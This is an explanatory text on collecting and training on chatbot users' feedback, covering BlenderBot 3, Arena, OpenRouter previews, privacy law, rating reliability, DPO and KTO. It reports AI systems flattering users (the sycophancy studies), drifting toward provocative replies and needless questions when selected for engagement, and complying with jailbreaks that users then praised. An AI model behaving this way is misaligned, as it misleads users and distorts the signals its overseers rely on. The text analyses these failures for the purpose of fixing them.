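### The first weekend

Meta opened the demo on 5 August 2022. Within days the chatbot was claiming that Donald Trump had won the 2020 presidential election and repeating anti-Semitic conspiracy theories, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022). Filters trained to recognise abuse may miss such statements, which can be false and bigoted without containing offensive words.

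Joelle Pineau replied for Meta on 8 August in a note added to the launch announcement by Shuster and colleagues. She called it "painful" to see some of the responses, but argued that public demos were important for building robust systems. By then Meta had collected 70,000 conversations, and a quarter of the participants had given feedback. Users had flagged 0.11 percent of 260,000 messages as inappropriate, down from 0.16 percent at launch. They had flagged 1.36 percent as nonsensical and 1 percent as off topic.

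On those figures, users had flagged about 290 messages as inappropriate. Crowdworkers who later judged a sample of the chatbot's messages from the first three months found 1.1 percent of them inappropriate, about ten times the share that users flagged. A low rate also does little to reassure the public, because journalists need only one bad reply for a story. Meta was right to warn people in advance and to publish the figures quickly. It would have been better still to include an estimate of how many bad replies go unreported.

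### Publishing the conversations

Unusually, Meta released the data publicly. It used software to remove identifying details before showing the conversations to crowdworkers, training on them or publishing them. The release includes crowdworkers' judgments of about 23,000 messages, and a filtered version that excludes people who ever triggered a safety classifier. Xu and colleagues described the collection as about ten times larger than existing releases.

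Publishing the conversations lets outside researchers check what live users teach a model, evidence that companies with popular chatbots otherwise keep to themselves. But nobody can withdraw a dataset once it is public, and removing personal details beforehand is difficult. Software finds a phone number easily, but it is much worse at noticing when a description fits only one person, such as a dentist in a named village who is divorcing a councillor. Meta told users in advance that it might release their conversations, which is the minimum for anyone else who releases conversations.

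### Comparison sites

A developer can also test a model on someone else's website. Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, shows a visitor replies from two unnamed models and asks which is better. It reveals the names after the vote and uses the votes to rank the models. Developers can enter unreleased models under code names, including several variants of the same model. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena normally tests an unreleased model until it has at least 1,000 votes, then gives the developer the results privately and removes the model.

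Arena also gives these developers conversation data to help them improve their models. In March 2024, LMSYS, which then ran the site, offered developers early access on request, but only to conversations that contained their own model's answers and that it would later share publicly (LMSYS, 2024). The current policy does not include those limits.

Arena gives visitors different assurances in its *FAQ* and its *Privacy Policy* (2025). According to the FAQ, it de-identifies anything it shares with developers or the public. In the policy, in force since 16 December 2025, it reserves the right to disclose personal information to AI developers so they can improve their products, and to publish data "including personal information". It adds that it does not necessarily control what the developers do with the information. Both statements could be true if Arena tries to remove personal details and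 reserves the wider right in case it misses some, but a cautious visitor would go by the policy.

The policy also tells people to read the terms of the AI companies whose models they use. They can't do this before typing if they don't know which models will answer, and they may not be able to do it afterwards if a model is identified only by a code name. Besides votes, Arena records actions such as highlighting or copying a reply. It keeps prompts for research even when a visitor talks to a single named model and casts no vote.

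Such a site lets the developer collect direct comparisons, without having to build a demo, from people who do not know which company's chatbot they are judging. However, visitors come to compare chatbots, so their questions may differ from those of someone using one at work. Organised groups can also rig the votes, as discussed later.

### Free previews of unnamed models

OpenRouter is a service through which programmers send requests to many companies' models. In April 2025 it began offering unreleased models from companies that wanted to stay anonymous. The first, Quasar Alpha, was free. OpenRouter warned in *“Stealth” model* (2025) that it would log every prompt and reply for itself and the laboratory behind the model, and said in *Quasar Alpha* (2025) that the logs might be used to improve the model. The laboratory was OpenAI, according to *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without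 Leaking the Provider* (2025), an article by Roo Code, which makes programming tools.

OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), updated on 14 September 2026, now explicitly gives users free access in return for their content. Users grant OpenRouter a perpetual, irrevocable licence to that content. If a model's listing discloses training, the anonymous company behind it may also use the content, but only to train that model. OpenRouter replaces each user's identity with a hash, a code that stays the same for one account but is hard to trace back to it, and forbids the company from trying to trace it.

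Recent previews have promised not to train on users' conversations. The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* reported in August 2026 that the unidentified company behind Ox Alpha would keep prompts and replies without training on them. OpenRouter's *Stealth* gives similar terms for Crouton Alpha, a model listed on 3 November 2026. A company can still use these records to find faults and measure how people use the model, so a preview can be a useful research demo without supplying training data. But users have to trust a promise from a company whose name they don't know.

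The agreement also requires users to guarantee that they have permission for everything they submit. A programmer who pastes in a customer database is guaranteeing permission on behalf of customers who have never heard of OpenRouter. The agreement forbids submitting health and financial information, but only the programmer can enforce that before sending the data.

| Design | What users get | Who receives their conversations | Who else may get them |
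|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 (2022) | A free experimental chatbot | Meta and its crowdworkers, unless the user unticks the box | Anyone, once Meta publishes the data |
| Arena (terms of December 2025) | Free use of many models | Arena and the models' developers | Anyone, for the portion that Arena publishes |
| Unnamed preview on OpenRouter (terms of September 2026) | Free use of an unreleased model | OpenRouter and a company it may not name | Buyers of anonymised content, if the user has turned on prompt logging |

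The last entry comes from a change to OpenRouter's general terms recorded in July 2026 by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks such changes. Turning on prompt logging now also turns on chat logging and lets OpenRouter license or sell the anonymised content.

### Training by default

People who use an ordinary chatbot may be supplying training data without having joined a demo. In October 2025, Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reported that Anthropic had begun to train on people's conversations with Claude unless they opted out. Anthropic had announced the change that August, along with a retention period of five years for people who allow training and 30 days for those who don't. Some leading American companies gave consumers no way to opt out, according to Stanford CIS's copy of the article.

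*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, the study behind that article, found that some developers keep chats indefinitely. Four of the six companies it examined appeared to train on children's chats and on data from their other products. The policies often left out essential information, so even a careful reader could not always tell what would happen to a conversation.

With an opt-out, a company counts silence as permission. Anthropic lists data from people who "allow" training, a group that can include people who never looked at the setting. The same disclosure lists chats from people who send feedback as a separate source, so someone who has refused training may still supply a conversation by pressing thumbs-down. A developer who collects data this way should say so beside the button, including whether it will take one reply or the whole conversation.

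### What European law asks

European data protection law applies whenever a developer handles information about an identifiable person, even in a free demo. The developer needs a legal basis for each purpose. One basis is consent, which people must be able to withdraw as easily as they gave it. Another is "legitimate interests", which lets a developer use the information without asking but gives people a right to object.

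In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion on how legitimate interests might cover AI. The developer has to identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue it, and check that people's rights do not outweigh it. That last step takes into account what users could reasonably expect, so a clear notice on the chat page helps the developer's legal case. The Board also said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely to reveal that data, whether someone attacks it or just asks it questions.

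Italy has gone furthest in enforcing these rules against a chatbot. Its regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and ChatGPT returned about a month later with clearer notices, a form for objecting to training and an age check. The regulator fined OpenAI 15 million euros in December 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The case shows that a regulator can change a product's design within weeks, but it is much weaker evidence of how courts will judge training on chats.

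Previews from unnamed developers pose a more basic problem. The Next Web points out that European businesses need a contract with a named processor (the company that handles data on their behalf) and an assessment of where the data goes. They can have neither if the company is anonymous. Even if a hash hides the user's identity from the developer, the user still doesn't know who the developer is.

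### Taking data back

If a user asks a developer to delete a conversation that nobody has trained on yet, the developer only has to find the record and its copies. Removing identifying details can make this harder, because the developer can't find a user's records if nothing links them to that user. A hash like OpenRouter's is a reasonable compromise. It lets the operator find one person's records without showing that person's name to the people who read them.

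Once a model has been trained on a conversation, the conversation's effect is spread across small changes to the weights, which later examples have changed again, so it can't be deleted like a stored record. The only sure way to remove it is to return to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the conversation and repeat the later training without that conversation. This is feasible for a developer who trains in a few large batches, keeps the saved copies and knows which conversations went into each batch, but much harder for one who updates the model every five hours. Researchers are developing "unlearning" methods that need less computation. These adjust the finished model to suppress what it learned from particular examples, but it is difficult to prove that nothing remains.

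The practical solution is to wait before training on conversations. If a developer holds them for a month, users who change their minds within that month can still have theirs completely removed. The drawback is that the feedback is older by the time the developer trains on it, which matters more for a system like Cursor's than it did for Meta.

Withdrawal matters because a model can sometimes repeat its training text word for word. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce real people's names, phone numbers and addresses from web pages. A model trained to imitate users' messages learns to produce their words. The risk is smaller if the messages serve only as prompts, because training then usually rewards only the reply, but a reply that repeats a user's address can still teach the model that address. Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates, since models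 memorise repeated text more readily. They can also plant invented phone numbers in the training data and check whether the finished model completes them.

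## What users' ratings measure and what they miss

Once users have agreed to share their conversations, the developer has to work out what they thought of the replies. Explicit signals are actions people take to give an opinion, such as clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, choosing a reason from a menu or writing what the chatbot should have said. Implicit signals are things people do for their own purposes that the developer interprets as an opinion. Explicit signals are rare because they take effort. The developer has many more implicit signals to work with, but has to guess what they mean.

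| What the user does | What the developer hopes it means | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Presses thumbs-up | The reply was good | The reply agreed with the user, or broke a rule the user wanted broken |
| Presses thumbs-down | The reply was bad | The reply was true but unwelcome, or a safety filter wrote it |
| Chooses a reason | The reply had that fault | The user picked the nearest item on the menu |
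| Writes a correction | The user knows a better answer | The user is mistaken, or lying |
| Rephrases the question | The reply missed the point | The question was vague, or the user now wants something else |
| Leaves | The reply was bad | The reply was all the user needed |
| Comes back | The chatbot is useful | The user depends on it, or the last answer didn't work |
| Keeps an edit | The edit was right | The user didn't check it |

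Some of these acts have opposite meanings in different products. A player who quits a game like LIGHT is probably bored, but someone who asks for a train time and leaves probably got what they wanted.

### What a click was worth on BlenderBot 3

The best public evidence on explicit ratings comes from the 227,637 BlenderBot 3 conversations that Xu and colleagues analysed. Only 19 percent of conversations contained a rating, and the 31 percent of users who rated anything did so sparingly. The researchers checked the ratings against crowdworkers' judgments of samples of the chatbot's messages.

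| What the user did | Number of messages | Share that crowdworkers called good |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Thumbs-down: other | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |

Crowdworkers agreed with nine in ten thumbs-up ratings, but they also called 82.5 percent of the unrated messages good, so they agreed mostly because the chatbot's replies were usually acceptable. A thumbs-down looks nearly useless. Crowdworkers called about 49 percent of the disliked messages good, an average that weights each reason for disliking a message by how often users chose it.

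If the samples are representative, a developer who treats every user rating as correct will reward about 5,000 bad messages and penalise about 27,000 good ones. By the crowdworkers' standard, 30 percent of the labels will be wrong.

Yet a thumbs-down carried more information than a thumbs-up. The same figures imply that users disliked about 5.8 percent of the bad messages and 1.2 percent of the good ones, a ratio of nearly five to one. They liked about 2 percent of the good messages and 1.1 percent of the bad ones, a ratio of only about two to one. Half of the thumbs-downs went to good messages because there were far more good messages than bad ones.

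This problem gets worse as the chatbot improves. If 95 percent of its messages were good and users kept the same habits, about 80 percent of the thumbs-downs would be on good messages. Users may well become harder to please instead. Either way, a developer can't assume a click means the same thing from one version to the next.

The crowdworkers could also be wrong. Xu and colleagues took the disagreement as a sign of how hard it is for people to assess conversation. Users know what they meant to ask, and a remark can offend the person who receives it without offending three strangers. So the 45.8 percent figure for "inappropriate" messages isn't a rate of false alarms. It makes sense to have someone read each flagged message, which is practical when flags are this rare, and in this case crowdworkers judged all 2,272.

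About 30 percent of participants held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages, by a cut-off that the researchers called "relatively arbitrary". These people rated few messages, which limited their effect on the ratings. They liked 1.5 percent of the chatbot's messages, compared with 2.6 percent in ordinary conversations, and they disliked fewer too. Their likes were less trustworthy, since crowdworkers called 80.9 percent of the liked messages good, compared with 91.7 percent in ordinary conversations. But crowdworkers agreed with their "off topic" and "nonsensical" flags slightly more often than with other people's.

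Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was genuine. A developer who discards every hostile conversation therefore loses honest ratings from the conversations where the chatbot behaves worst. Crowdworkers judged 2.4 percent of the chatbot's messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations, compared with 0.6 percent in the rest. These averages could still hide a few users who deliberately give false ratings, and a later section covers how to remove them.

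### Who rates, and why silence is not approval

Conversations with at least one rating averaged about two and a half ratings across roughly a dozen chatbot messages, so even people willing to rate skip most messages. What they skip isn't random, since people may be least willing to rate when a conversation absorbs them. Anthropic notes that people are more likely to rate exchanges that stand out as helpful or problematic, so its data probably contains too many of both. Pressing thumbs up or thumbs down in Claude also shares the full conversation with the company, which gives people discussing something private a reason not to rate.

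The group of users who rate conversations can change even if the rating button stays the same. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 563,612 rated interactions with Claude from October 2024 to November 2025. The share of thumbs-up rose from 73 percent in December 2024 to 84 percent in October 2025. Better models may explain the rise, but software development also made up a shrinking share of the conversations. If programmers stop reporting crashes because the code now works, the ratings improve and the remaining complaints come from different people about different subjects.

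Most messages get no rating, but a missing rating doesn't mean the message was satisfactory. In the BlenderBot 3 data, unrated messages were about as good as the average message, so the lack of a rating gave almost no information about quality. Crowdworkers called 17.5 percent of the unrated messages bad, which implies about 460,000 bad messages without a rating. Users gave a thumbs-down to about 29,000 bad messages, or roughly one in seventeen of all the bad ones.

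Users flagged an even smaller share of inappropriate messages, at most 4 percent. Crowdworkers' judgments imply that there were about 30,000 such messages, but users pressed "inappropriate" on 2,272 messages, and crowdworkers thought nearly half of those were good.

Developers can cheaply estimate how many bad messages users miss by paying crowdworkers to judge a random sample of unrated messages. The researchers had crowdworkers judge 6,207 unrated messages, and a random sample of that size gives the share of bad ones to within about one percentage point. Without such a sample, a developer can't tell whether complaints fell because the chatbot made fewer mistakes or because fewer users reported them.

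Other explicit signals are even rarer. At Meta, users gave a "love" reaction to about 0.1 percent of responses. Implicit signals are attractive mainly because explicit ones are scarce.

### Staying, writing more and sounding happy

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) compared several implicit signals using 3.1 million BlenderBot messages. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict how a user would react to a reply, such as whether the user would answer at all, answer in twenty words or more, or answer joyfully in at least five words. They then had a chatbot write twenty candidate replies and used each classifier to pick the highest-scoring one. The chatbot stayed the same, so the results show what kind of reply each signal selects for.

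Choosing replies that kept the user talking raised the share of controversial replies from 17 to 24.5 percent and the share of unfriendly ones from 9 to 12.5 percent. Crowdworkers liked the chosen replies no better than the chatbot's usual ones. Pang and colleagues suggest that these replies may provoke people into answering once more.

Choosing replies that drew long answers worked better overall. Crowdworkers preferred them to the usual replies, with wins exceeding losses by 12 percentage points. But users can write long answers out of anger as well as interest, and the share of unfriendly replies again rose to 12.5 percent.

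Selecting for joy gave a margin of 9.5 points and halved the controversial replies to 8.5 percent. That looks like the best of the three, although the researchers warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects. Someone who has just lost a parent, for example, won't answer joyfully even to a good reply.

Selecting replies by any of the signals tested also made the chatbot seek information from users more often. The share of replies that did so rose from 32.5 percent to as much as 60 percent, and some of the questions were off topic. Asking a question is an easy way to get a user to respond, even when the chatbot doesn't need to ask.

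The researchers also tried to predict how many more turns a conversation would last, but couldn't train a useful classifier, probably because a conversation's length depends too little on any single reply. Distant outcomes, such as whether a user comes back next week, generally pose this problem. They may matter more than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but it is much harder to tell which reply caused them.

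### Reading the next message

Users also give feedback within the conversation, such as by writing "no, shorter" or asking the same thing again. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such feedback in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who used GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS comes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena.

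Researchers who read 109 conversations in full distinguished praise from four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing it out and correcting it, and asking for something the reply left out. More than half of users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. By comparison, BlenderBot 3's users gave a thumbs up or down to only about 4 percent of its messages.

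Finding the feedback automatically was harder. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label every message in those conversations. Only 61 percent of the messages it marked as feedback contained any, and it found only 36 percent of all the feedback. A newer model would probably do better, but even people didn't fully agree on the labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two readers scored 0.74 when sorting messages into praise, complaint or neither, and 0.60 when naming the exact type.

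The labelling model's instructions also matter, because two developers with the same records and different instructions could train on opposite verdicts. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) describes a method in which a model judges users' next messages as positive or negative, with an optional neutral category. The model is instructed to count "okay", or moving on to the next stage, as positive, and to lean towards negative if a message sounds neutral. Counting moving on as positive is reasonable when a person is guiding a system through a task, because it usually means that the last step worked. In open conversation, however, people also move on when they have given up.

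Users' praise turned out to be a poor guide to which responses are good. Liu and colleagues read through examples and found that users tended to praise a model when it went along with an improper request. Many of the praised exchanges from Chatbot Arena were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model into breaking its rules, and users gave the praise to encourage it. A developer who rewards every praised response will therefore reward some responses that comply with jailbreaks.

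A complaint at least shows which reply a user wanted changed, so the researchers tested whether a model could learn from the content of complaints. They took requests whose first reply had drawn a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini write new replies, either from the request alone or with the complaint included. They trained two small open models, Vicuna and Mistral, on these new replies. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, models trained on the replies written with the complaint scored higher in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users, they scored lower in all four.

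One explanation from Liu and colleagues is that complaints often reveal wishes the user hadn't stated. A model trained on them may learn to guess at unspoken wishes, which does harm when the instructions were already clear. For example, if one user gets a chart and then asks for axis labels, it doesn't follow that everyone who asks for a chart should get them.

The simpler method of encouraging replies that users praised and discouraging those they complained about also had mixed results. It improved Mistral but left Vicuna almost unchanged on MT-Bench and lowered its WildBench score from 26 to between 21 and 24. These were small models learning from conversations with 2023 systems, so the mixed results matter more than the exact scores. Engineers can find many faults by reading follow-up messages, but the messages are much less dependable as automatic labels.

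### When people rate advice

When users' mistakes all push in the same direction, collecting more ratings doesn't average them out as it would random mistakes, and the model learns the error more reliably. The clearest case is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is false or against their interests.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants, that measured how people rate sycophantic AI. In two, people imagined being in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse users' actions about as often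 as commercial models do or to avoid endorsing them.

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the two experiments where the paper gives percentages, they also said they were 13 percent more likely to return with similar questions. In the live conversations, the difference in quality was about half a point on a seven-point scale. That is modest for any one person, but a developer comparing two versions across millions of ratings would see it clearly and might mistake it for an improvement.

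Meanwhile, the advice left people less prepared to settle their disputes. After the live conversations, people who had talked to the endorsing chatbot were 25 percent more convinced they were in the right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, half of the endorsed participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. Participants often described the endorsing models as "objective" or "fair", so asking users to rate objectivity wouldn't solve the problem.

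One of the experiments also showed that ratings can depend on things other than the reply. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the text and told others that an AI had written the same text. People rated it about 0.6 points higher when they believed it came from a person, but the label made no significant difference to how much the advice swayed them.

The researchers acknowledge a gap in their experiments, which compared approval with disapproval but had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show that people would rather hear that they were right than that they were wrong, but not that they prefer flattery to a tactful reply that takes both sides seriously. All the participants were also in the United States, and people in other cultures may expect different things from advice.

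### Rated before the regret

People in an experiment know they are being studied, so it helps to look at ordinary users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues used the Claude ratings to study what they call disempowerment potential, which a conversation has if it could lead the user to believe something false, adopt a moral judgment that isn't really their own, or act against their own values. Examples include a chatbot confirming that a partner is manipulative after hearing one side of the story, or writing an emotional message that the user sends unchanged. Severe cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common type, severe distortion of the user's beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300.

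Users gave a thumbs-up in 79.8 percent of rated interactions. The rate was higher where a classifier had found moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whether it involved beliefs, moral judgments or actions.

The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. The share of thumbs-up ratings fell well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs. These users often expressed regret. For example, some who had sent messages that Claude wrote said things like "I should have listened to my own intuition." When users had adopted a false belief, ratings stayed above average because most of them still believed it.

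Users often rate a response before they know its consequences. Someone who asks for help with a message to an estranged sister can rate the wording at once, but may not learn for days whether sending it was wise. By then the conversation is over, and few people go back to change their rating.

The study can't show that people liked these conversations because of the disempowering parts. Sharma and colleagues point out that they rated whole conversations rather than single replies, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. A person in distress may have pressed thumbs-up because the chatbot was kind and patient, rather than because it gave a one-sided verdict. The comparison also pools data from fourteen months. The share of thumbs-up ratings and the share of flagged conversations both rose during that time, so timing alone could explain part of the gap.

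A weaker conclusion is well supported, and it is enough to worry a developer. If users noticed and disliked this kind of influence, their ratings should have been lower, and they weren't. Anyone watching only the thumbs would have had no warning. (OpenAI relied partly on favourable user data before its GPT-4o update of April 2025, discussed later.)

The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude produce up to 32 answers to each, and picked the one the reward model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the reward model did not noticeably favour them, as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had, or select against them.

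### Choosing a signal

Before training on any signal, a developer should:

- Write down the innocent and the harmful reasons a user might have for the act, and look for a detail that separates them. Leaving after one answer is different from leaving after asking the same question three times.
- Pay people to judge a random sample of messages with the signal and without it, then work out how much more often the signal appears on good messages than on bad ones. Repeat this for each new version.
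- Keep the reasons for a thumbs-down separate, and have someone read every report of a rare but serious fault.
- Use the signal to pick the best of several replies and read the winners before changing any weights. If they provoke, flatter or ask needless questions, training will probably make the model do more of it.
- Ask some users again a week later, especially about advice, when they know how it turned out.
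- Use experts instead of ratings where users can't check the answer or have a stake in hearing a particular one.

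## Turning feedback into training

A developer can use feedback to choose conversations for the chatbot to imitate, to train a reward model that scores new replies, or to adjust the chatbot directly. Imitation is the simplest of these, and BlenderBot 3 is a good test of how well it works.

### Imitating conversations

Training a model to imitate a conversation makes it slightly more likely to produce each word of that conversation, given the words before it. LIGHT's models learned from players this way, and Xu and colleagues tested the method and several alternatives on BlenderBot 3. To save computing time, they used a version with 3 billion parameters (weights) instead of the public chatbot's 175 billion.

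They measured quality as the share of replies that their main reward model classed as good. They also scored, from 0 to 100, how closely the wording matched replies that lab members had written.

| What the small model trained on | Quality score | Match with experts' wording |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3's original data | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Plus everything users wrote | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| Plus everything the chatbot wrote | 84.2% | 16.6 |
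| Plus the chatbot's rated messages, with users' own ratings | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Plus the chatbot's messages, labelled by a reward model that learned from users' ratings | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Plus only the messages that the main reward model called good | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| Plus the chatbot's messages, good and bad, labelled by the main reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, after a second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

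(Every row after the first also includes some public dialogue data, which made little difference by itself. The paper's text gives 90.4 percent for the second round, apparently repeating the first-round figure.)

Training the chatbot to imitate users' messages made it worse, which is unsurprising given how many of those messages were poor. Training it on all of its own messages changed little, probably because they included both good and bad ones.

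The quality score rose to 90.3 percent when the small model imitated only the messages that the main reward model selected as good. Adding the bad messages as examples to avoid raised the score by just 0.1 points more, although it improved the match with experts' wording more clearly. Most of the measured gain in the first round therefore came from imitating the chatbot's better replies, not from imitating people.

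The quality scores probably exaggerate the gain, because the reward model that labelled the training examples also graded the results. The match with experts' wording, which doesn't depend on the reward model, rose by little more than a point over both rounds.

### Training a reward model

A binary reward model takes a conversation x and a reply y and produces a number r(x, y), which is high if people would probably call the reply good. The logistic function, σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^−r), turns that number into a probability between 0 and 1. If z is 1 for a reply that someone rated good and 0 for one they rated bad, the loss is:

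loss = −z log σ(r(x, y)) − (1 − z) log(1 − σ(r(x, y)))

Only one of the two terms counts for each reply, since either z or 1 − z is zero. Training changes the reward model's weights to make the average loss smaller. Suppose the model gives a reply a 90 percent chance of being good. The loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.1, if the user pressed thumbs-up, and −log 0.1, or about 2.3, if the user pressed thumbs-down. A rating that contradicts a confident prediction therefore has a large effect on the weights, which is useful if the rating is honest and harmful if it isn't.

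Xu and colleagues trained reward models on different sets of labels and tested them on messages about which three crowdworkers agreed. A model trained only on live users' ratings was 80.7 percent accurate. Removing ratings from users who often disagreed with the model's predictions raised this to 82.0 percent. Training on crowdworkers' labels gave 88.8 percent, and combining the two sources gave 89.2 percent.

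In a separate comparison, 1,931 crowdworker labels gave 82.5 percent accuracy, compared with 80.7 percent from about 79,000 live ratings. Adding the live ratings to a few thousand crowdworker labels raised accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points, but beyond about 7,700 labels the gain was never more than half a point. The gap is too large to dismiss, although these tests favour crowdworkers, whose verdicts also decided what counted as correct.

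Live users mainly contributed conversations. The crowdworkers judged messages from the public demo, so even the reward model trained on their judgments learned from what real users had talked about. A developer with a modest budget should therefore consider paying for a few thousand judgments of real conversations before trying to collect more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Even a reward model trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is more useful than the ratings themselves. Users had rated few of the chatbot's messages, but a reward model can label all of them. It can also reduce the effect of some careless ratings, because it learns what rated messages have in common. Training directly on users' ratings gave a quality score of 85.1 percent, while training on the reward model's labels gave 89.5 percent.

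### Tuning on pairs with DPO

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's score as a target, but it also has to stop the chatbot from changing too much. Let π be the chatbot in training and π₀ the version before tuning, so that π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot gives reply y in conversation x. Training tries to maximise:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

The first part is the average score of the chatbot's replies. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without that penalty, the chatbot could drift towards strange text that the reward model scores highly only because its training data contained nothing similar.

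This procedure is slow and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning when the data consists of pairs of replies. The usual reward model for pairs has this loss, where y₊ is the reply that someone preferred and y₋ the one they rejected:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

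Only the difference between the two scores matters. The loss is small when the preferred reply scores much higher.

The shortcut rests on a known result, that the best possible chatbot under the objective above satisfies π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). It takes the old probabilities and multiplies them by more for replies with higher rewards. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and nobody can calculate it in practice because it is a sum over every possible reply. To rearrange the equation, write g(y) for log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], which measures how much likelier the new chatbot makes a reply than the old one did. It is zero if nothing has changed and negative if the reply has become less likely. Then:

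r(x, y) = β g(y) + β log Z(x)

Both replies in a pair answer the same message, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

loss = −log σ(β g(y₊) − β g(y₋))

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot to make the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with the chatbot before training. It gives the most weight to pairs of replies that the chatbot currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO worked at least as well as existing methods on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

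DPO needs pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and most demos don't produce them. If one person likes a joke and another dislikes a recipe, the two replies answer different prompts, so the Z(x) terms, which depend on the prompt, don't cancel. Arena collects such pairs, but an ordinary demo shows one reply, and reading two is a lot of extra work for someone who just wants an answer.

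### Tuning on thumbs with KTO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a method for single replies that people have marked good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. The losses are:

- for a good reply, λ₊ × [1 − σ(β(g(y) − z₀))]
- for a bad reply, λ₋ × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − g(y)))]

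Here g(y) is the same change in likelihood as in DPO. The reference point z₀ is the chatbot's overall drift from its old version, which engineers estimate by pairing messages with replies to other messages in the same batch. A good reply's likelihood has to rise by more than this drift before the loss falls much, so making every reply more likely at once doesn't help. As before, β controls how quickly further change stops affecting the loss. The weights λ₊ and λ₋ set how much good and bad examples count.

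Thumbs data suits KTO mainly because each rating applies to a single response. A developer can also weight good examples by λ₊ and bad ones by λ₋ to correct for a surplus of either. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that λ₊ times the number of good examples is between 1 and 1.5 times λ₋ times the number of bad ones. By October 2025, 84 percent of the Claude ratings described earlier were thumbs-up. With λ₊ at 1, the rule would put λ₋ between 3.5 and 5.25.

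That corrects the numbers but not the errors in users' feedback. On BlenderBot 3, about half of the thumbs-downs were for messages that crowdworkers judged good, and a weight of 5 would multiply those mistakes along with the real complaints. The rule also makes sense only if producing good replies matters more than avoiding bad ones. Where a bad reply could do harm, the researchers suggest giving bad examples more weight than this rule allows.

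KTO can also tolerate some false ratings. DPO gives most weight to the pairs that the chatbot gets most wrong, including pairs that someone labelled the wrong way round. KTO's loss levels off at both ends, so a rating that strongly contradicts what the chatbot has learned has little effect on training. This protection is weak at the start, when g(y) and z₀ are both near zero and a false rating affects training as much as an honest one. The levelling off may also keep the chatbot from learning something correct but difficult.

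None of this helps when most users make the same mistake. If most people like a flattering reply and a few object, KTO with equal weights favours the majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that settling disagreements this way conflicts with many theories of fairness. DPO can do worse in an extreme case, leaving the minority's choice more likely if the old chatbot already strongly favoured it.

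In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. It still beat DPO on one 7-billion-parameter model after the researchers discarded 90 percent of the good examples. In another test, they kept only one reply to each message, which removed 72 percent of the data. KTO then won 63 percent of comparisons with reference answers. DPO won 60 percent using all the data, and the difference was within the margin of error.

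These results make KTO a reasonable first choice for training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. However, the training data came from academic datasets of replies that had been compared with each other, which the researchers then split into good and bad. Ratings from live users are less consistent, as the BlenderBot 3 demo showed.

### The Cringe loss and BlenderBot 3x

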